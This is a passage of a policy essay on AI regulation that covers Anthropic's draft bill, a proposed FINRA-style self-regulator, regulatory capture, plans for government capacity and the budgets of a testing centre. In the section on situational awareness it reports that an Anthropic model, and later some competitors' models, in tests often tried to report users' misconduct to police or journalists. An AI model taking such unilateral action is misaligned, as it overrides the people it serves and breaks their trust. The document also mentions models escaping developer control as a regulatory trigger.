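Anthropic's draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have had to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the draft would have barred every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model.

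The attack on Hugging Face would not have met this standard, since it killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The word "imminent" might also have excluded a model that could help someone build a biological weapon until there was evidence that someone was trying to build one. By then, officials might have had little time to go to court.

Many advocates of AI safety reacted angrily. In Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argues that the draft would have left the public less protected than it is under existing law. He objects that it would have stopped states from suspending dangerous models while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. To suspend a model, an agency head would have had to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would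 have had to consider the harm to the developer.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable". He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, the rival House bill. But he thought the draft was weaker overall and gave officials almost no power to write further rules. He also warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

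The one respectable reason Bullock saw to limit the government's emergency powers was that a president might abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had cause to worry about this after the export controls in June. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded from the same provisions that the company was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at any moment. Both explanations fit the text, so Anthropic's intent is hard to establish.

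Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October. He said the company would revise the wording on preemption to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He defended court involvement as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He said the damage threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He added that Anthropic was looking for ways to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators.

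Cimino pointed out that the draft would have let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, and Mowshowitz agreed that this was a big improvement on earlier proposals. He also said that the draft did not replace export controls or other national security powers. That seems to conflict with the ban on suspensions by other agencies, so a court might have had to decide whether the government could send another letter like the one in June.

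The company was also criticised for asking too much of the industry. According to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the draft's definition of a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

The episode does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard because policy did not shift. Anthropic did act, and its draft fell short of the company's own June policy on when to override state law. But it promised changes within two days of the leak, and in November Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in the opposite direction, so that stronger state laws would survive. Publicity probably helped, because only a few congressional offices had the draft before the leak.

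### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the AI industry pay for its own regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body that would test frontier models for dangerous biological, cyber and deceptive capabilities. Independent experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

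At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. The Trump administration was considering a similar watchdog, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

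The main argument for the plan is that an industry body could pay salaries that the government cannot. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whose paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards. Supporters of private governance add that AI companies or other interest groups could capture a government regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists teachers, doctors, lawyers and the media among the groups whose economic interests AI threatens, and which might therefore press a regulator to hold AI back.

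A self-regulatory body funded by AI developers may hesitate to fail their models. An independent board would help, but the FAA's experience with delegated certification shows that formal authority has little effect when the regulated company employs most of the experts. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) uses financial history to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has objected to a few companies writing the rules for everyone.

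The plan would also need legislation from Congress. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) explains that competitors who agreed on common rules without a law could be accused of running a cartel. FINRA avoids this because federal law authorises it and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. An AI version would also need a public supervisor, with enough specialists to recognise a bad test.

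### Evidence against capture

Officials often have to consult companies because only developers know how they trained a model or what happened in their internal tests. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that the companies supplying this expertise also have an interest in the outcome. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials, who mixed useful information with points that served the company. Officials without experts of their own would find it hard to separate the two.

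The companies also lobby against one another. In 2025 Anthropic urged members of Congress to vote against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Amodei called "too blunt". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the bill while OpenAI objected to it. When companies disagree, legislators get a second expert opinion, and the industry has a harder time presenting one position as technically necessary.

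But the disagreement has limits. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a forum post, concluded that every American frontier developer opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that all except Anthropic supported federal preemption even without adequate federal rules. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, which is binding but mostly required what the company already did. Companies may sincerely support such laws and still benefit when competitors have to adopt the same practices.

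The best evidence against regulatory capture is that the government restricted Anthropic's models in June and pressed OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Industry representatives told Politico that companies feared lobbying too hard could bring export controls or other retaliation. One adviser said they were "walking on eggshells", according to The Next Web (2026). An industry that had captured its regulators would have little reason to fear retaliation. The June measures are weaker evidence against capture by a single company, because a government that can punish one developer by letter can also favour another.

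### Whether capture comes early or late

The two most likely cases of capture so far both involve rules that never took effect. In one, Trump withdrew the stricter order in May 2026 after executives reportedly objected. The withdrawal favoured the industry, but it is not clear that the objections were decisive, and nobody has shown that the order would have served the public better.

SB 1047 is a slightly stronger case. Newsom's own agencies later recommended the bill's audits and shutdown requirement, which suggests that his veto left the public somewhat worse off. That doesn't prove that the companies caused the veto, and the agencies could learn from the incidents of 2026, which had not happened when Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

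Bernstein's life cycle cannot be tested on American AI policy yet, because there is no federal AI regulator with powers to lose. Stigler was right that an industry may shape the law from the start, but he expected companies to seek rules that kept competitors out. AI companies have more often tried to weaken or prevent rules. A future regulator could still decline in the way Bernstein described, as companies hire its staff and public attention moves elsewhere. Early influence would make that decline more likely, because an agency that began with few powers and little expertise of its own would be less able to resist the industry.

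This makes preemption more important than most other details of the first federal law. California or New York can correct the mistakes of a weak federal law if Congress leaves the states free to go further. If the law overrides state rules, only Congress can correct them, and the companies can concentrate their lobbying there.

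## Proposals to build government capacity in advance

In most of the cases so far, governments lost time because they lacked specialists, information or legal powers. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 call for governments to build this capacity before a crisis. If that works, governments can choose to avoid part of the regulatory lag. The British testing institute grew from about 30 technical staff to more than 100, which suggests that a government can build expertise when it wants to. It is less clear that most governments will pay for experts before a crisis or listen to them during it.

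### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid heavy rules for now but prepare to regulate competently if that became necessary. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that its military uses will make some government oversight necessary, and that the institutions needed will take years to build.

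They oppose detailed early rules because governments have predicted technology badly. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Four months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model it was built on. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but an important model could clearly fall below the threshold. An agency with the power to update the definition of a covered model could have responded sooner than a legislature.

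Winter and Bullock want the government to have information, expertise and flexible powers instead of such rules. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would in effect have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not oppose the idea.

The essay also supports a bipartisan federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects only certain employees responsible for dealing with catastrophic risks, so it may not help an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a danger. The federal bill would also cover dangers that don't involve breaking the law. Winter and Bullock point out, for example, that a company could probably have legally released a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone.

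### Testing the expected-value argument

The strategy is "radical" because it would have governments devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to preparation. The argument is that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify its cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

This leaves out how large the positive effect would be. Suppose a measure costs *C* and has probability *p* of working. If it works, it lowers the chance of a disaster by *r*, and the disaster would cost *V*. The measure is worth its cost if *p* × *r* × *V* is greater than *C*.

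Suppose a measure costs $84 million, the largest annual budget in the plans discussed below, and has a 5% chance of working. If the disaster it aims to prevent would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of the world's economic output, the measure breaks even if it lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.0017 percentage points when it works. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, it would have to lower that chance by about 1.7 percentage points. The smaller reduction is easy to believe, but the larger one is a lot to expect from one office. The calculation supports spending much more than the United States does now, but it doesn't support nearly unlimited spending.

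More seriously, the argument leaves out the chance that a measure does harm beyond wasting money. If the measure also had a 5% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, perhaps by giving an abusive government a new power, the expected harm would cancel out the expected benefit. Higher stakes would not change this, because they would increase both equally. Winter and Bullock limit the argument to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. The argument then depends mostly on that judgement, which is easier to accept for a testing laboratory than for a power to shut down a company's models.

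Like money, expertise and political influence are limited. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and a politician who uses influence on one bill has less for the next. If almost every measure passes a calculation, the calculation doesn't help anyone choose between them. Supporters of a ban on frontier AI could use the same arithmetic. Winter and Bullock would reply that a ban sacrifices innovation as well as money, and that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They admit this is only a rough heuristic.

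### Awareness, agility and response

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a more practical plan in November 2025. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, divides preparation into three capacities.

The plan uses "situational awareness" to mean the ability to track what AI can do. The government depends on companies to volunteer much of this information, and companies have reasons to hold it back. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that one of its models, in certain tests, often tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation. Under the plan, officials would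 therefore work out in advance how to make reporting and testing compulsory if the voluntary system failed.

"Policy agility" is the ability to change rules quickly. A federal rule can take two to three years from proposal to implementation. In 2025, officials took 180 days just to write the administration's AI Action Plan, and in that time the length of software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled. Egan and colleagues propose a standing group of agencies that would write playbooks for different dangers that list the relevant legal powers and whom to inform.

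The government already has many emergency powers. Declaring a national emergency gives the president access to more than 130 of them, and agencies can sometimes skip public comment on a rule for "good cause". In 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a vulnerable network product. A playbook listing these powers would save officials from searching for the right one during a crisis, but only if someone kept it up to date. The government's main plan for cyber incidents, however, went eight years without a substantive revision.

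The third capacity is "incident response", which means containing an incident and learning from it. The plan recommends regular exercises with companies and a full-time review board that could compel them to provide information. An earlier board for cyber incidents showed what such a body can do. After Chinese state-backed hackers accessed American government email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, Microsoft published a mistaken account of the cause. The board's report the next year blamed avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture at the company. However, the board's members worked part-time, could not demand evidence, and completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. The private evaluators who reviewed the Hugging Face attack in 2026 could not demand evidence either.

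The two plans differ most on emergency powers. Egan and colleagues want officials to know how to use them. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out any large expansion of them, because a government could use such powers to punish its opponents. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a company that had taken a lawful position in a contract negotiation.

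The export controls on Anthropic in June, two months after the essay, gave both sides some support. With a playbook, officials might have known what evidence they needed before sending the letter. But a playbook could also have made such letters easier to send, unless it required written reasons and an end date.

### What the American testing centre could buy

In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated what the American testing centre would need to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan. It put the cost of a "limited" centre at $26 million a year and an "equipped" one at $84 million. The centre had about $15 million at the time, including a loan. Egan and colleagues had earlier estimated $59.2 million.

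| Plan | Cost per year | Staff | Computing | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited | $26 million | About 57* | About $1.8 million* | Core tests of new models for the gravest risks, basic standards, two meetings a year with outside groups |
| Egan and colleagues | $59.2 million | 100 | $5 million | 35 specialists in particular risks, 20 general evaluators and AI scientists, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel |
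| IFP, equipped | $84 million | About 185* | About $5.7 million* | A wider set of tests run more often, work with the intelligence agencies, help with incident response and threat reports |

*Estimated from IFP's cost per employee and its percentages for overhead, contracts and computing.

Most of the money would go on staff. Egan and colleagues budget about $342,000 per employee, which covers a $190,000 salary, benefits and overhead. In late 2025 OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for a job on its evaluation team. The centre would therefore pay less than the companies even with the larger budgets.

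The computing budget would make the results more precise. In one of the centre's tests on a simulated company network, a single attempt could use 100 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that attempt would cost $1,000, and $5 million would pay for 5,000 attempts, enough to run ten models 100 times each on five such networks. If a model succeeded in 70 of 100 attempts, its true success rate would probably lie between 60% and 79%, compared with 35% to 93% if it succeeded in seven of ten.

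These estimates describe a fully staffed centre, which would take time to build even after a new appropriation, because recruits need to arrive, get security clearances and build tests. IFP expects the workload to ease somewhat later, because a good set of tests can run for years before it needs a major update, and the people who built it can move on to other work. That may be optimistic if models learn to do well on familiar tests.

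### Whether money or political will is missing

One objection is that the United States already knows how to build such a centre and has chosen not to. IFP's list of funding sources supports this objection. The centre's parent agency has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and its leaders can redirect roughly 70% of it without a new law. An equipped centre would need about 8% of the whole account. The money would come from other laboratories, but this option shows that Congress is not the only obstacle.

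Money would also not guarantee the centre influence. Transformer reports that the decision to restrict Anthropic's models resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, his former AI adviser and several business leaders. The centre's director had reportedly received a briefing on the model, but no official had a legal duty to take his staff's advice, and a budget of $84 million would not create one. Egan and colleagues propose quarterly reports to Congress, with unclassified versions for the public, which would at least give the centre's experts an audience outside the White House. A law could go further and require officials who restrict a model to publish the centre's assessment or explain why they rejected it.

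In July, Bullock (2026) restated the case for radical optionality and accepted that some people would see it as giving the government new powers and hoping it would not invent reasons to use them. He could not promise that nobody would abuse those powers. A reader replied that the Supreme Court had ruled a week earlier that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and thought this would make it hard to build an expert staff. Winter and Bullock rely partly on the White House and Congress to supervise regulators, but White House supervision gives no protection if the White House itself is misusing the regulators.

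Some forms of capacity carry less of this risk than others. A government that is good at testing models mainly learns more about them. But a government that can suspend models can also use that power to force a company to cooperate on unrelated matters, so the power needs stronger limits.

### Using AI inside government

Governments could also keep up by using AI themselves. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the American government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies and may become unable to respond to problems AI creates. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department held 70–90% of federal AI contracts. Those figures date from before April 2025, but some causes of the gap are slow to change, such as old computer systems, complicated purchasing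 rules and little reward for officials who take risks.

AI tools could save time at several points:

- **Finding out.** Software could watch government systems for intrusions and sort incoming reports. A tool that flagged OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal might have saved most of the 12 days before Services Australia replied.
- **Examining models.** Evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem. An AI system could do the first reading and pass suspicious cases to a person.
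- **Deciding.** Officials could use AI to compare public comments, look for possible compromises and check whether a draft rule conflicts with existing law.
- **Enforcing.** Agencies could check companies' filings continuously instead of sampling them.

How much time AI saves depends on how much of the work it cannot speed up. Suppose a rule takes 30 months, with 18 spent on research and drafting and 12 on consultation, negotiation and court cases. If AI makes the research and drafting five times faster, the rule still takes 15.6 months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 15-fold in that time, compared with about 180-fold over 30 months. Even faster tools could not get the rule below 12 months unless the government cut back on deliberation.

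Vaintrob warns that a government that moves slowly now is more likely to adopt AI in a rush later, for example after a crisis. Officials would then have little time to test systems, train staff or arrange a backup. They would also have less bargaining power if only a few companies sold the best models. Vaintrob recommends gradual adoption, a few safeguards simple enough to keep using in an emergency, and teams of outside experts ready to join the government at short notice.

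An AI regulator would probably have to buy these tools from the companies it oversees. It could come to depend on them, as the FAA has depended on Boeing, especially if it used a company's model to evaluate that company's own products. Buying from several developers and having people check a sample of the results would reduce this risk.

Uneven adoption could also weaken the checks on a president. If the White House or one department used advanced AI long before Congress and the courts did, it could do more work and make more decisions than they could review. Vaintrob notes that this could happen without anyone planning it. Replacing staff with AI would remove another check, because employees can object to an order or testify about it, as engineers at the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1972.

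Winter and Bullock suggest allowing governments to use only "law-following" AI, which would refuse illegal orders. That might stop obvious crimes but would help less where the law is disputed. Lawyers could not say for certain, for example, whether the June letter to Anthropic had a sound legal basis.

### Whether waiting is the mistake

People who expect dangerous systems soon may reject the idea of preparing now and regulating later, because there may not be enough time to regulate later. A well-funded testing centre might recognise a dangerous model but have no power to stop it, and Congress might need another year or two to grant that power. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. They use this to warn that Congress would rarely correct a bad law overriding state rules, but it is also a reason not to rely on Congress to act in time.

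They answer that advocates of stricter rules should still support these measures, which are better than nothing and more likely to pass. They also accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. By late 2026 some forecasters thought it was imminent, which weakened the case for waiting within months of the essay's publication.

Winter and Bullock support a compromise in which legislators pass rules that apply only if a specified trigger occurs. This gets the slow work of legislating done before the danger arises, but legislators have to choose the trigger early, when they know least. Leicht warned that developers could also try to stay just below it.

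### What governments had adopted by December 2026

The United States had adopted little of this. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the testing centre in fiscal year 2027, close to IFP's "limited" budget. Five weeks into that year, the centre's funding was still $10 million. In June, a House committee had approved a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but the bill had not become law.

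This was not because the White House opposed the idea. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported in January that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported a permanent centre. But he wanted it to focus on technical standards, a narrower job than the one IFP costed.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force partly resembles the group of agencies that Egan and colleagues proposed, but it is temporary. The government could extend its work or transfer it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Trump also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks, according to La Nación. Neither body adds evaluators. Testing under the June executive order remained voluntary, and most new legal duties to disclose information came from the states.

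Europe went further, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, though generally not people who report dangers that don't break any law. Britain came closest to following the plans because it started building its testing institute before any comparable incident, but it did not promise the extra money until October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.
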